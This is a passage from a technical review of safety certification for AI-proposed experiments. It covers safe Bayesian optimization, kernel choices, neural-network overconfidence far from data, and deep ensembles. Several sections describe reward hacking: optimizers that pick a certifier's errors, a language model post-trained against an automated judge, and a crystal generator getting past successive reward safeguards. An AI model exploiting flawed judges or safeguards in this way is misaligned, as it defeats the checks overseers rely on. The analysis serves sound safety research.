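The 2022 experiments were harder. On a proton accelerator, the algorithm adjusted 16 magnets while keeping 224 signals, mostly from loss monitors and collimators, below their limits. The main version finished twice without shutting down the beam. A version that changed one setting at a time triggered a shutdown, which Kirschner and colleagues attributed to a misspecified model or to noise in a signal close to its limit. That experiment had no safety margin and merged all 224 signals into their maximum, which is less smooth and harder to model. They recommend adding a margin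 and using shorter length scales, both of which slow the search.

The accelerator version also uses many measurements. Each cycle takes 2d runs to choose a direction and 10 more along the line, so 16 settings require 42 runs per cycle. The laser delivers a measurement in under a second, but a chemist with 200 runs could not complete five cycles. *BOIDS* (2024) reports that LineBO's search performance is no longer competitive with the best high-dimensional methods, though that comparison did not consider safety.

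### Assuming that settings act separately

An additive kernel treats the constraint function as a sum of functions that each depend on one or a few settings. A run then provides information about every protocol that shares one of its settings, even if the other settings are very different. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses additive kernels in an algorithm called SafeCtrlBO.

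Suppose the flask peaks at 62 °C under standard conditions, at 70 °C with a faster feed, and at 69 °C with a warmer coolant. A Gaussian process whose kernel contains only single-setting terms adds the two effects. With exact readings, it predicts 77 °C for the combination with σ = 0, so the protocol passes whatever the value of β. In a real flask, fast feeding and weak cooling reinforce each other, and the combination could peak at 95 °C. Many accidents are interactions of this kind, which such a kernel cannot represent.

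Including higher-order terms removes the false certainty but also much of the saving. Wang and colleagues' test on a physical motor controller with six settings used all six orders of interaction, so it provides little evidence on whether a simpler kernel would be safe. SafeCtrlBO broke a threshold 39 times over five sessions of 100 runs each. Most of these violations were of performance limits, and Wang and colleagues report none of the energy limit that protects the hardware. In simulations with up to 10 settings, SafeCtrlBO never broke its limits, while an unconstrained optimizer broke them 12,557 times in 20,000 queries on the 10-setting task.

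Even for the simplest additive kernel, the theoretical bound on the number of expansion runs still contains a product over all the settings. If each setting spans one length scale and the uncertainty has to fall to half its starting value, 9 expansion runs are enough for two settings, 15,625 for six and about 282 million for ten. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

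### Searching a compressed space

Another approach uses an encoder to compress each experiment into a short list of numbers, called a latent point. The search runs over these latent points, and a decoder turns the chosen one back into an experiment. Wei, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems*, show when the safety guarantee still holds after this compression. A stationary kernel depends only on the distances between points, so if the encoder preserves every distance, calculating the bound in the latent space gives the same result as in the original space.

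The HdSafeBO algorithm was tested on a simulated arm whose 3,575 control parameters were compressed to 325. On artificial functions, with 1,000 dimensions compressed to 50, about 81% of its samples were safe, compared with 77% or 78% for competing algorithms. SafeOpt never got beyond its starting points.

HdSafeBO's guarantee is weaker than SafeOpt's, which helps explain the safe share of 81%. It requires only that each run, taken separately, be safe with at least a chosen probability. If that probability is below 50%, the algorithm uses the favourable end of the interval, so in the flask it would accept a protocol whenever μ − βσ was below 80 °C. For higher probabilities it uses the cautious end. Wei and colleagues carried out 504 trials over a month with a paralysed patient who had electrodes implanted in the spinal cord. Three settings counted as unsafe because they caused large leg movements,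 though without pain or injury. This is encouraging, but clinical knowledge had already restricted the search and supplied 132 starting configurations. They warn that an entirely unexplored problem could produce more unsafe decisions.

The condition on distances also limits what the method can certify. No map can compress a whole 1,000-dimensional cube into 50 dimensions without shortening some distances. The proof needs the condition to hold only among experiments that the decoder produces, which is enough when the algorithm proposes its own candidates. If another AI system proposes an experiment, the certifier has to encode it first, and the encoder may discard the feature that makes the experiment dangerous.

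### How a learned map hides a hazard

Deep kernel learning puts a neural network inside the kernel. The network φ turns each experiment into a list of features, and an ordinary kernel k compares the features, so the similarity of two experiments is k(φ(x), φ(x′)). Training fits the network and the kernel together to the past results. Unlike Euclidean distance, the network can learn from data which differences between molecules matter.

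But the network can only learn differences that appear in its training data. Suppose none of the chemist's past reagents contained an azide, a chemical group that can decompose explosively. Nothing in training requires the network to represent azides, so it may map a new azide reagent to nearly the same point as a familiar safe one, a failure called feature collapse.

Suppose the only past run peaked at 62 °C, with the same starting guess and kernel variance as before and β = 2. If the azide protocol is three length scales from that run, the upper bound is about 90 °C and the program rejects the protocol. If the network places it 0.1 length scales away, σ falls to 1 °C, the upper bound falls to 64 °C, and the program accepts a protocol for which the interval should have been widest.

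The theorem does not prevent this, because its conditions no longer hold. If two experiments have identical features, every function in the kernel's RKHS takes the same value at both. A reaction that peaks at 62 °C in one and 95 °C in the other lies outside that space, so no norm bound B is large enough. If the features are 0.1 length scales apart, the function could belong to the space, but its norm would have to be at least 33, and the chemist assumed 2. Using B = 33 everywhere would block nearly every experiment. The standard proof also treats the kernel as fixed in advance, but deep kernel learning fits it to the same noisy readings the bound is supposed to cover.

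The natural remedy is to train the network to preserve distances between the original inputs, as Wei and colleagues did for the spinal electrodes, and to check the result before the first experiment. This works if those distances are meaningful. For molecules they mostly are not, so preserving them would bring back the problem the learned features were meant to solve. Freezing a network trained on other data avoids fitting the features to a few safe runs, but the frozen features may carry no information about the hazard.

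### Learning the prior from related tasks

A laboratory that has studied many similar reactions can use its records to choose the kernel, the length scale and the starting guess for the next reaction. Sui and colleagues did this in a simple form in their rat experiment. Meta-learning automates the choice by selecting a prior that would have given valid and reasonably narrow bounds on the earlier tasks. Rothfuss and colleagues developed such priors for safe Bayesian optimization, and Wang and colleagues cite that work as an example from precision motion control.

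This is the most direct source of a norm bound, and its guarantee depends more on the number of earlier tasks than on the number of settings. If the new reaction is statistically interchangeable with n earlier ones, the chance that its norm exceeds all of theirs is at most 1/(n + 1). The largest of 19 norms would therefore be a valid bound with at least 95% probability, and reaching 99% would take 99 reactions. But the laboratory would need to know those norms, and finite data give only a lower limit for each. The calculation also doesn't apply if an AI system proposes the new reaction because it differs from the earlier ones, as it may do.

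### Kernels built for proteins and molecules

Researchers can design a measure of similarity from knowledge of the field instead of learning it. *Linear-scaling kernels for protein sequences and small molecules outperform deep learning* (Parkinson and Wang, 2023) introduced xGPR, a software library that uses such measures at scale. One of its kernels compares two proteins by cutting each into overlapping pieces of nine amino acids and adding up the similarities between all pairs of pieces, one from each protein. The proteins can therefore differ in length. A similar kernel for molecules compares atoms together with their surroundings.

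A protein of 250 amino acids has 242 such pieces, so comparing two proteins directly takes tens of thousands of steps. xGPR avoids this by representing each protein x as a list of numbers z(x), called random features, such that the product z(x)ᵀz(x′) approximates the kernel. It sums the features over the pieces once per protein and then fits a linear regression, which requires computation only in proportion to the amount of data. xGPR fitted more than 400,000 data points in under seven minutes. An exact Gaussian process would need 1.3 terabytes of memory for that many points, and it ran out of memory at about 21,000 points on the same graphics card.

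With one-hot inputs, xGPR predicted more accurately than convolutional neural networks on 8 of 11 protein benchmarks and tied on another. Parkinson and Wang also compared its calibration with published results for five neural methods. Their score is the gap between the prediction intervals' stated and actual coverage, averaged over all levels from 1% to 99%. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0, and intervals of zero width would score about 0.5.

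| Benchmark | xGPR | Best neural method | Ensemble of networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal stability, mixed species | 0.014 | 0.190 | 0.306 |
| Virus shell, trained on random mutants, tested on designed ones | 0.108 | 0.336 | 0.393 |
| Virus shell, trained on seven mutations, tested on the rest | 0.137 | 0.281 | 0.355 |
| Protein G domain, trained on three mutations, tested on the rest | 0.016 | 0.273 | 0.379 |
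| Protein G domain, trained on two mutations, tested on the rest | 0.030 | 0.107 | 0.427 |

The best neural method's calibration error score is 2 to 17 times xGPR's. This is strong evidence against using a network's raw uncertainty, although a correction on held-out data might remove much of the difference. Even for xGPR, a score of 0.137 means that coverage was off by almost 14 percentage points on average. The score also weights the 10% and 95% intervals equally, whereas a safety certificate depends on the tails of the predictive distribution.

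The approximation can also make the variance too small far from the data. Parkinson and Wang find that 512 to 1,024 random features are generally enough for computing the variance. But a model with 1,024 features has only 1,024 unknown weights, and several hundred thousand measurements can determine all of them precisely. The variance may then be small even for a protein unlike any in the data, so xGPR can lose the property that made Gaussian processes attractive for safety.

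*Kermut* (Groth, Kerrn and colleagues, 2024) introduces a kernel for predicting the effects of mutations. It gives two mutations a high similarity if they occur in similar surroundings, lie close together in the folded protein, and are about equally plausible according to a model trained on protein structures. A second term compares whole sequences using features from a protein language model, a network trained on large numbers of natural sequences. On 217 sets of laboratory measurements, the predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.66 with the measured values, compared with 0.61 for the best neural competitor. For four of the datasets, the computation took about 10 minutes instead of more than 400 hours.

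Groth and colleagues looked more closely at those four datasets and found that Kermut's intervals had roughly the right coverage overall. It was much less clear that predictions with larger σ also had larger errors, which certification depends on. The relationship was poor on one dataset, and σ generally varied little within a test. If σ is nearly the same for every candidate, the bound μ + βσ is just the best guess plus a constant, and it can't distinguish a reliable prediction of 76 °C from a doubtful one of 74 °C.

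The proteins in the benchmark are also close to known ones. One of the four datasets covers 4,996 of the 5,434 possible single mutants of a protein with 286 amino acids. When Groth and colleagues trained Kermut on single mutants and tested it on double mutants, its uncertainty rose, as it should. But Kermut assumes that the protein keeps its shape, and it cannot handle insertions or deletions.

### How much of the premise is left

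The claim that Gaussian processes cannot scale is now mostly wrong as far as computing is concerned. Groth and colleagues call their cubic scaling a technical limitation rather than a fundamental one, and xGPR supports this view. The claim is also weak for prediction and ordinary optimization. In one simulated search by Parkinson and Wang, xGPR started with 384 random variants of a protein and chose up to 480 more. It found the best variant among almost 150,000 in 30 of 50 repetitions. A neural surrogate should therefore be compared with a Gaussian process that has a suitable kernel and a length scale scaled to the dimension, since beating a badly fitted one proves little.

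The claim still holds for whole-run safety. The largest of these tests that kept SafeOpt's guarantee had 40 parameters, and HdSafeBO reached thousands only by compressing them and weakening the guarantee. Switching to a neural network does not remove this difficulty. With 50 settings to adjust, one safe run certifies only 10⁻⁴³ of the search space with any surrogate, unless the certifier assumes more about how the outcome behaves elsewhere. A Gaussian process makes that assumption explicit in its kernel and norm bound, where a chemist can at least dispute it. In a neural network, the assumption is implicit in the architecture and training, so experiments are needed to find out how the network behaves away from its data.

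## Why neural networks stay confident far from their data, and why searching makes it worse

The most common kind of neural network alternates weighted sums with rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative numbers with zero. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that when such a network sorts inputs into classes, its confidence in one class approaches 100% along almost every straight line leading away from the origin, whether or not that class is correct.

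### Why confidence approaches 100%

Each ReLU is either off and outputs zero, or on and passes its input through unchanged. As long as no ReLU switches, the network is a series of weighted sums, so it reduces to a single weighted sum plus a constant. The network is therefore piecewise affine, meaning that it divides the input space into regions within which every class score has a constant slope.

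N units have at most 2^N on/off patterns, so the number of regions is finite. Each region is convex, meaning that a straight line between two of its points stays inside it. As s grows, the points s·x move outwards from an input x along a ray. Because the regions are convex, the ray cannot leave one and return to it. With finitely many regions, it must eventually enter one that it never leaves.

In that last region the score of class k is

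f_k(s·x) = s·(v_k · x) + a_k,

where v_k holds the slopes and a_k is a constant. The network converts scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. For the class m whose score rises fastest along the ray, this gives

confidence = 1 / (1 + Σ_{k≠m} exp( −s·(v_m − v_k)·x + a_k − a_m )).

Every exponent falls without limit as s grows, so the sum goes to zero and the confidence goes to 1. The proof requires that no two classes have identical slopes in a region, a very weak condition for a trained network. The word "almost" excludes directions where two classes tie for the fastest rise.

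Suppose the chemist trains a small classifier on past runs, some of which overheated. Its only input is c, the number of degrees by which the coolant is colder than usual, and the past runs cover c = 0 to 10. Training produces these two scores:

safe: 0.4·max(0, c) − 0.2·max(0, c − 5)

overheats: 2

| Coolant colder by (°C) | Score for "safe" | Lead over "overheats" | Confidence in "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
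| 0 | 0 | −2 | 12% |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 3 | 1 | 73% |
| 20 | 5 | 3 | 95% |
| 40 | 9 | 7 | 99.9% |
| 80 | 17 | 15 | 99.99997% |

The last ReLU switches at c = 5, and beyond that point the lead grows by 0.2 per degree without limit. The classifier is 73% confident at the edge of the data and 99.9% confident at four times that distance, although it has no additional evidence. Its answer may also be wrong, because very cold coolant can slow the reaction so much that the reagent builds up unreacted and then reacts all at once.

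Dividing every score by a constant, a standard way to calibrate a classifier, does not help. Halving the scores only moves the point where confidence reaches 99.9% from 40 degrees to 75. Rejecting low-confidence answers also fails, because the answers far from the data have the highest confidence.

The result depends on the architecture. Hein and colleagues also proved that if a network is built from bumps centred on the training inputs, with the same shape as the squared exponential kernel, its class probabilities approach equality far from the data because all the bumps fade to zero there. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) showed a partial remedy for ReLU networks with two classes: a probability distribution over the weights keeps the limiting confidence below 100%.

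### Predicting a temperature instead of a class

A certifier for the flask usually predicts the peak temperature. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves a similar result for this case. Outside the range of its data, a two-layer ReLU network's output quickly becomes linear along any direction from the origin, whereas the prediction of a Gaussian process with a stationary kernel returns to its prior mean.

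The uncertainty causes more trouble than the prediction. A common design gives the network two outputs, a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), and trains them by minimizing the sum over past runs of

ln σ(x) + (y − μ(x))² / (2σ(x)²).

For a single run, this is smallest when σ equals the size of the prediction error. The sum includes only experiments that have been run, so nothing in training ensures that σ grows in untried regions. Even a perfectly trained σ would describe only aleatoric uncertainty, whereas the danger in those regions comes mostly from epistemic uncertainty.

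Suppose that as the coolant went from 0 to 10 degrees colder than usual, the average peak fell from 84 °C to 76 °C, and the variation between runs fell from 1.5 °C to 1.2 °C. Networks often output the logarithm of σ, which keeps σ positive. If the peak and the logarithm of σ both keep falling in a straight line, then at 40 degrees colder the network predicts a peak of 52 °C with σ = 0.6 °C. With β = 2, the upper bound is 53 °C, and the protocol passes easily. The chemist's Gaussian process would give an upper bound of about 90 °C, so the protocol would fail.

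Detlefsen, Jørgensen and Hauberg (2019), in *Reliable training and estimation of variance networks*, observed this failure on a wavy curve with noise that increased from left to right. The learned mean fitted the curve almost perfectly within the data but poorly outside it. The learned variance was too small even within the data, and it did not increase outside. It was too small within the data because a flexible network can pass so close to its training points that the remaining errors, and with them σ, shrink towards zero. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2026) still lists overfitting of the variance among the main problems with such networks.

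Detlefsen and colleagues therefore designed an architecture whose intervals widen away from the data, as a Gaussian process's do. Their network blends the learned variance with a fixed, larger value η, and the weight on η rises with the distance to the nearest of a set of reference points that represent the training data. Like a Gaussian process, it needs a meaningful measure of distance between experiments. *Robust uncertainty estimates with out-of-distribution pseudo-inputs training* (2022) keeps the architecture unchanged and trains the network to be uncertain on artificial inputs outside the data. Somebody has to choose where to put those inputs, and a hazard may lie elsewhere.

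### Gaps between clusters of data

An untried experiment can also lie between known ones. The chemist may have records of slow additions and very fast ones, but none in between. The argument about rays does not apply to such a gap, but the estimated uncertainty can be too low there for a different reason.

Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, studied networks with a probability distribution over their weights, where the spread of the predictions serves as the uncertainty. Exact calculation of that distribution is impractical, so most methods use a simplified version. One popular version, Monte Carlo dropout, switches units off at random and measures how much the prediction changes. For a network with a single hidden layer and no dropout on its inputs, the variance is

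Var f(x) = Σᵢ Var(wᵢ)·max(0, aᵢ(x))² + Var(b),

where aᵢ(x) is the weighted sum entering unit i, wᵢ is that unit's output weight and b is a constant. Each squared term is flat and then curves upwards, so the total is a convex function of x. Between two points, a convex function never exceeds the larger of its two end values. If σ is 1 °C at both clusters of runs, it is therefore at most 1 °C everywhere on the line between them, and no amount of further training can change that.

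A second popular simplification gives every weight its own independent normal distribution. Foong, Burt and colleagues proved that along certain lines, including many through the origin, the variance in the gap is at most the sum of the variances at its two ends, so σ could be at most 1.4 °C. By comparison, the chemist's Gaussian process, with runs at 1 and 9 mL/min, gives σ = 9.8 °C halfway between them.

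More accurate calculations for the same network showed high uncertainty in the gap, so the overconfidence came from the simplification rather than the network. With two or more hidden layers, both simplified versions can in principle represent any pattern of uncertainty, but in practice training often produced one that was still too confident in the gap.

Ordinary benchmarks miss this problem because they test on a random sample of the data. In *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Li and colleagues (2019) instead sorted each dataset by one input, trained on the outer thirds, and tested on the middle third. The method with independent weights was among the best on random splits. When tested on the middle third, it failed on two datasets about as badly as an ordinary network, whose average log-likelihood was dozens or hundreds of units below that of the best method.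 A difference of ten units means the model gave the true outcomes about 22,000 times less probability density.

### What the theorem implies for a real experiment

Hein and colleagues point out that their theorem requires an unbounded input space, so it does not apply directly even to images, whose pixel values have fixed limits. Experimental inputs are also limited. A pump has a maximum rate, a chiller has a minimum temperature, and doubling every entry of a one-hot protein encoding does not produce another protein. The theorem therefore does not prove that a network is overconfident about any particular molecule or protocol, nor does it give a distance at which overconfidence begins.

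Networks can still be overconfident when inputs are limited to a valid range. Hein and colleagues brightened images of random noise until ordinary classifiers were 99.9% confident that they showed, for example, a digit or an animal. The median brightening factor was between 1.5 and 28, depending on the dataset. When they then forced the pixels back into the valid range, at least 98.7% of the images still received more than 95% confidence. Without brightening, average confidence on noise was between 46% and 83%, so the amount of false confidence varies a lot between unfamiliar inputs.

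When an experiment has many settings, even a bounded space contains points far from the data. If every past run used the middle fifth of each setting's range, the corners of the permitted space are five times as far from the centre as the corners of the region those runs cover. For proteins, the natural measure of distance is the number of mutations. Within one linear piece of a network, each mutation adds a fixed amount to the score, so 50 typical mutations would change the score 25 times as much as two would.

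Fahlberg, Freschlin and colleagues (2023), in *Neural network extrapolation to distant regions of the protein fitness landscape*, tested such predictions far from the training data. They took networks trained on single and double mutants of GB1, a small protein that binds antibodies, and used them to design variants with 5 to 50 mutations. Predictions far from the data were so extreme that they were probably invalid. Retraining one network from different random starting weights barely changed its predictions for variants with up to two mutations, but the predictions diverged for variants with more.

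They then tested thousands of designs in the laboratory. Success was high at 5 and 10 mutations and fell sharply beyond that. Among the designs chosen for detailed study, all five with 5 to 10 mutations bound more strongly than the natural protein, and all five with 20 mutations bound more weakly. The networks therefore remained useful at 2.5 to 5 times as many mutations as their training data contained, which is much better than one would expect from the theorem alone. But a designer could find that limit only by making the proteins, which for a safety certificate would mean running the dangerous experiments.

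### How a search collects the certifier's errors

In practice, an optimizer chooses the untried experiment by searching for the highest predicted performance among those that pass the safety test. The test is therefore wrong much more often about the chosen experiments than about the candidates as a whole.

Suppose an AI system proposes a million protocols, of which 1%, or 10,000, would overheat. The certifier's upper bound wrongly falls below 80 °C for 2.5% of the unsafe protocols, so 250 of them enter the safe set. If the certifier also passes 40% of the safe protocols, as in the earlier examples, the safe set holds 396,250 protocols and the false certification rate is 0.06%. A chemist who ran 200 of them at random would have about a 12% chance of running at least one that overheats.

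An optimizer instead picks the protocols with the highest predicted yields. Concentrated reagents and fast feeding can raise both the yield and the heat, so unsafe protocols may have higher predicted yields than safe ones. Suppose the predicted yields of safe and unsafe protocols follow normal curves with the same spread, but the 250 unsafe protocols have a higher average. The table shows the expected share of chosen protocols that would overheat.

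| Protocols chosen | No difference in yield | Unsafe higher by 1 standard deviation | By 2 | By 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 2,000 | 0.06% | 0.7% | 3.5% | 8% |
| Top 200 | 0.06% | 1.4% | 12% | 41% |
| Top 20 | 0.06% | 2.4% | 30% | 92% |

The certifier is the same in every cell, but a better optimizer makes its certificate less safe. With a difference of two standard deviations, choosing the top 200 raises the share of unsafe protocols from 0.06% to 12%, and choosing only the top 20 raises it to 30%. The 250 errors are enough to fill a campaign of 200 runs, so a low false certification rate across the whole safe set cannot rule out a disastrous campaign. The figures depend on the normal curves, and the effect reverses if unsafe protocols have lower predicted yields, for instance because heat destroys the product and the yield model has learned this.

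The safety limit adds to the problem. When hotter protocols give better yields, the best permitted protocol tends to have an upper bound just below 80 °C. If that bound is 79.9 °C, the protocol is unsafe if its true temperature exceeds the bound by more than 0.1 °C. A protocol in the middle of the safe set could tolerate a much larger error.

Hein and colleagues measured how easily a search finds such errors. They trained an image classifier to be undecided about random noise, and its average confidence on new noise images was 10%, the lowest possible with ten classes. They then searched for small changes to each noise image that would raise the confidence, and the average rose to 98.5%. When they also ran the search during training and taught the classifier to be undecided about the images it found, the average after a search fell to 11.2%. But on another dataset, a classifier trained this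 way still gave more than 95% confidence to about half of the noise images that had been brightened.

### Why held-out data give no warning

The usual way to check a surrogate is to keep some past experiments out of training and compare its predictions with their outcomes. For the million protocols, this check would reveal no problem. The bound is correctly calibrated, because it is designed to fail 2.5% of the time and does. Wrongly certified protocols make up 1 in 4,000 of the candidates, so a random held-out set of 1,000 has a 78% chance of containing none. A much larger set would only confirm the 0.06% rate, which applies to protocols chosen at random but not to those the optimizer chooses.

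*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same problem for language models that learn from an automated judge. In its simplest model, a generator produces bad outputs with a small probability ε, and the judge wrongly scores them higher than good ones by a margin γ. The judge's mean squared error on typical outputs is ε(1 + γ)², which is small because bad outputs are rare. Training the generator against the judge multiplies the odds of a bad output by e^(bγ), where b is the optimization strength. With ε = 0.1% and γ = 1, the mean squared error is 0.004, but training raises the share of bad outputs from 0.1% to 13% at b = 5 and to 96% at b = 10.

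They propose collecting expert labels on outputs that an optimized generator might produce, instead of on typical ones. In their simple model, using typical outputs requires roughly 1/ε times as many labels. In experiments on clinical notes, correcting the judge with typical outputs left the problem in place, while correcting it with their samples reduced it. The method assumes the judge is not too far from the truth, which they acknowledge usually can't be verified. It is also harder to use in laboratories, because labelling a protocol that might overheat means running it, whereas an expert can read a bad clinical note without harm. Conformal methods can correct for some of the shift by reweighting old data, but they also need past experiments that resemble the chosen ones.

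A held-out set of more distant cases is a better test but may still mislead. Fahlberg and colleagues found that the convolutional networks predicted existing quadruple mutants well, but individual ones did worse than simpler networks at designing proteins with 5, 10 or 20 mutations. Finding sequences that truly have high fitness is harder than predicting the fitness of given sequences, because a search selects for the model's overestimates.

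### Evidence from molecules, proteins and crystals

In the published cases, the model that misled the search predicted performance, not hazard. The same can happen with a safety model when the safety limit excludes candidates that score well, because underestimating the hazard then lets some of them through. In drug design, for example, software estimates how well a molecule fits a protein. According to *In Search of Beautiful Molecules*, a generator may attach long flexible chains that touch the protein in more places. This raises the score but makes the molecule a worse drug. *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery* notes that such a score does limited damage when chemists use it only to rank finished molecules, but much more when it guides generation.

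Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues (2025), in *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design*, designed potential cancer drugs with and without a limit on how much the molecules could differ from the training data. Without the limit, the predicted properties improved steadily while the molecules became less and less like any in the data. With the limit, which gave no reward for a molecule unless it was similar enough to a known one, the generator rediscovered gefitinib, an approved drug that they had removed from the data. They did not make the unfamiliar molecules, so the evidence against those predictions is indirect. They also warn that similar molecules sometimes behave very differently, so a molecule can meet the similarity limit and still have a wrong prediction.

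Wijaya, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Inverse Molecular Design via Alignment with Molecular Dynamics*, searched for molecules with a specified electron energy, penalized candidates on which several networks disagreed, and checked the resulting designs with quantum-chemical calculations. The designs missed the target by 0.95 eV on average, and the gap between this error and the surrogate's predicted error was 0.89 eV, so the surrogate had placed the designs almost exactly on target. Their method had the smallest gap of those compared, so the uncertainty penalty may well have helped, but the surrogate's predictions still left out nearly all of the remaining error. Some of the targets lay outside the range of the training data, which made the task harder than ordinary design.

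A second predictor can reveal errors that the first one misses. In *Inference-Time Steering Across Scaffolds and Epitopes for Sample-Efficient De Novo Nanobody Design* (2026), a search for small antibody-like proteins used 53% of its budget on one framework because a structure predictor rated it highly, but none of the resulting designs passed a check with a different predictor. Neither predictor is a laboratory measurement, so this shows that the models disagree, not necessarily that the proteins would fail.

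*Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator* (Prakash, Höllmer and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed record of a search getting past successive safeguards. The researchers rewarded a generator for crystals that a learned energy model rated as stable compared with known competing compounds. The generator moved to a family of lithium–oxygen compositions that the model wrongly rated as extremely stable. After the researchers capped the reward, the generator moved to compositions with few known competitors, where almost anything looks stable. They then withheld judgement on such compositions but did not penalise them, and in one run the share of these compositions rose from 19% to 58%. Most of the increase came from pure elements in new arrangements, which made up 53.5% of that run's apparent discoveries.

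A direct penalty for pure elements closed that loophole. With all the safeguards in place, 45.5% of outputs counted as new and at least nearly stable, up from 13.4% before training. Slower quantum calculations confirmed 63 of 67 stability claims but could not settle another 21 for compositions with few known competitors. A learned surrogate can therefore remain useful under heavy optimization, but Prakash and colleagues added each safeguard only after the generator's outputs had got past the previous ones. This trial and error was acceptable because a crystal wrongly predicted to be stable wastes only some computing time.

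## Deep ensembles: using disagreement between networks as the warning

A single network's output does not show that its prediction for an unfamiliar protocol is a guess. Several networks trained on the same past runs might reveal this by disagreeing, because training makes them agree only where there are data. Fahlberg and colleagues saw this when they retrained a GB1 network. A deep ensemble uses the disagreement between its networks to estimate epistemic uncertainty. The method is simple and has become the default for neural networks, but a certificate based on it is reliable only to the extent that disagreement predicts error.

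### From five networks to one upper bound

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed the recipe in 2017. One trains the same architecture several times, often five, on the same data. Each copy starts from different random weights and usually receives the data in a different order, so training can end at a different function. Network m outputs a mean μₘ(x) and a variance σₘ²(x). Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, give the standard way to combine M such networks:

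μ(x) = (1/M) Σₘ μₘ(x)

σ²(x) = (1/M) Σₘ σₘ²(x) + (1/M) Σₘ (μₘ(x) − μ(x))²

These are the mean and variance of a mixture, as if the chemist picked one of the networks at random and drew a temperature from its normal curve. The first term of the variance is the average noise that the networks predict, and represents aleatoric uncertainty. The second term is the variance of their means, and represents epistemic uncertainty.

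Suppose the five networks predict peaks of 55, 62, 70, 78 and 85 °C for an untried protocol, each with a noise standard deviation of 1.5 °C. The mean is 70 °C. Noise contributes 2.25 to the variance and disagreement contributes 115.6, so σ is 10.9 °C. With β = 3 the upper bound is about 103 °C, and the certifier rejects the protocol. The method should work this way, and the result is close to what the chemist's Gaussian process would give far from its data.

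### When all five networks are wrong together

For the reagent with the azide group, which no past run contained, the five networks predict 61, 62, 62, 63 and 62 °C, but the real reaction peaks at 95 °C. The mean is 62 °C and the disagreement term is 0.4, which gives a standard deviation of 0.63 °C. The bound, the mean plus three standard deviations, is then 63.9 °C. Adding the noise term raises σ to 1.6 °C and the bound to 66.9 °C, so the protocol still passes with 13 °C to spare.

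A larger multiplier would not solve the problem. Rejecting this protocol would take a β of about 11, and with noise of 1.5 °C, the certifier would then also reject every protocol with a predicted peak above 63.5 °C, even when the networks agreed perfectly and their predictions were correct.

Training more networks doesn't help either. Let m(x) be the average prediction over all possible random starts. The ensemble's error then has two parts:

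T(x) − μ(x) = [T(x) − m(x)] + [m(x) − μ(x)]

The first bracket is the error that networks share on average whatever their starting weights, here about 33 °C. The second bracket is the error that comes from having drawn these five particular networks. Its typical size is the spread divided by √5, here about 0.3 °C. Disagreement measures only this second error. Using a hundred networks would reduce it to about 0.07 °C but leave the 33 °C unchanged. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) makes the same point about networks that stand in for engineering simulations: members that converge to similar solutions give narrow intervals even when their common prediction is wrong, and the calculation does not compare the new input with the training inputs.

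μ + βσ is a valid bound only if the error the networks share stays below a known multiple of σ(x) at every protocol the program might pick. In the Gaussian-process theorem, that multiple comes from the norm bound B, but random starting weights provide no comparable way to get one.

In Bayesian terms, it would also suffice for the five networks to be independent draws from the correct posterior. The true function would then behave like a sixth draw, so the chance that the true peak exceeded all five predictions would be 1 in 6, by the same counting as for the norms of earlier reactions. Even then, the 1 in 6 figure applies only to a protocol fixed in advance, not to the one that looks best out of thousands.

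Ordinary training does not produce posterior draws, as a linear model makes clear. Suppose one of its inputs records whether the reagent contains an azide. That input was 0 in every past run, so changing its weight never changes the fit, and training leaves the weight at its random starting value. The five models then disagree about azides only because they started with different weights. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves the general version for linear models with more inputs than data points and noiseless data:

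ensemble variance at x = α² ‖Px‖²

Here α is the standard deviation of the starting weights, and Px is the part of x that no combination of past runs can reproduce. If the true weights vary between problems with a standard deviation τ, the correct posterior variance is τ²‖Px‖². The ensemble's uncertainty is therefore in the right directions, but its size depends on α, which is a training setting. Starting weights with a standard deviation of 0.63 °C would give the spread in the azide example. Doubling α would double that spread without adding any information about azides. Young confirmed the formula with ensembles of 256 linear models, whose measured variance was typically within 2% of the predicted value.

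If α equaled τ, the ensemble would be correct. A chemist could try to match them, but would need to know how strongly unfamiliar chemical groups tend to affect the temperature. A Gaussian process needs the same kind of knowledge for its kernel. Many networks also use weight decay, which pulls unused weights towards zero. In the linear example, this would eventually make all five models predict that azides have no effect.

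Real networks are not linear, so these formulas help explain the mechanism but don't predict the spread of a particular ensemble. However, *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024) notes that the argument for treating the spread as uncertainty came from older kinds of ensemble, and that recent evidence suggests it does not apply to networks with more parameters than data points.

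### Graph networks that barely disagree

Molecules are a natural input for graph neural networks, which represent a molecule as atoms joined by bonds. The networks repeatedly update each atom's features using those of its neighbours, a process called message passing. Vieira and colleagues tested whether ensembles of these networks capture uncertainty on eight datasets: traffic speeds on a road network (PEMS), five other networks (Cora, CiteSeer, Tolokers2, Artnetviews and Chameleon) and two collections of molecules (MolHIV and a 5% sample of QM9). Each ensemble had five members, and they repeated every experiment ten times.

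The main measure was the probability that a model assigned to the true outcomes. In image recognition, where most of the evidence for ensembles comes from, an ensemble typically assigns the true outcomes about 20% more probability than a single network. The graph ensembles assigned less than 1% more in classification, including on MolHIV. In regression the gain was typically about 5%. It peaked at roughly 14% on Chameleon, where it varied a lot between runs. On QM9 the ensemble predicted more accurately than a single network, but its calibration error rose from 0.57 to 0.60.

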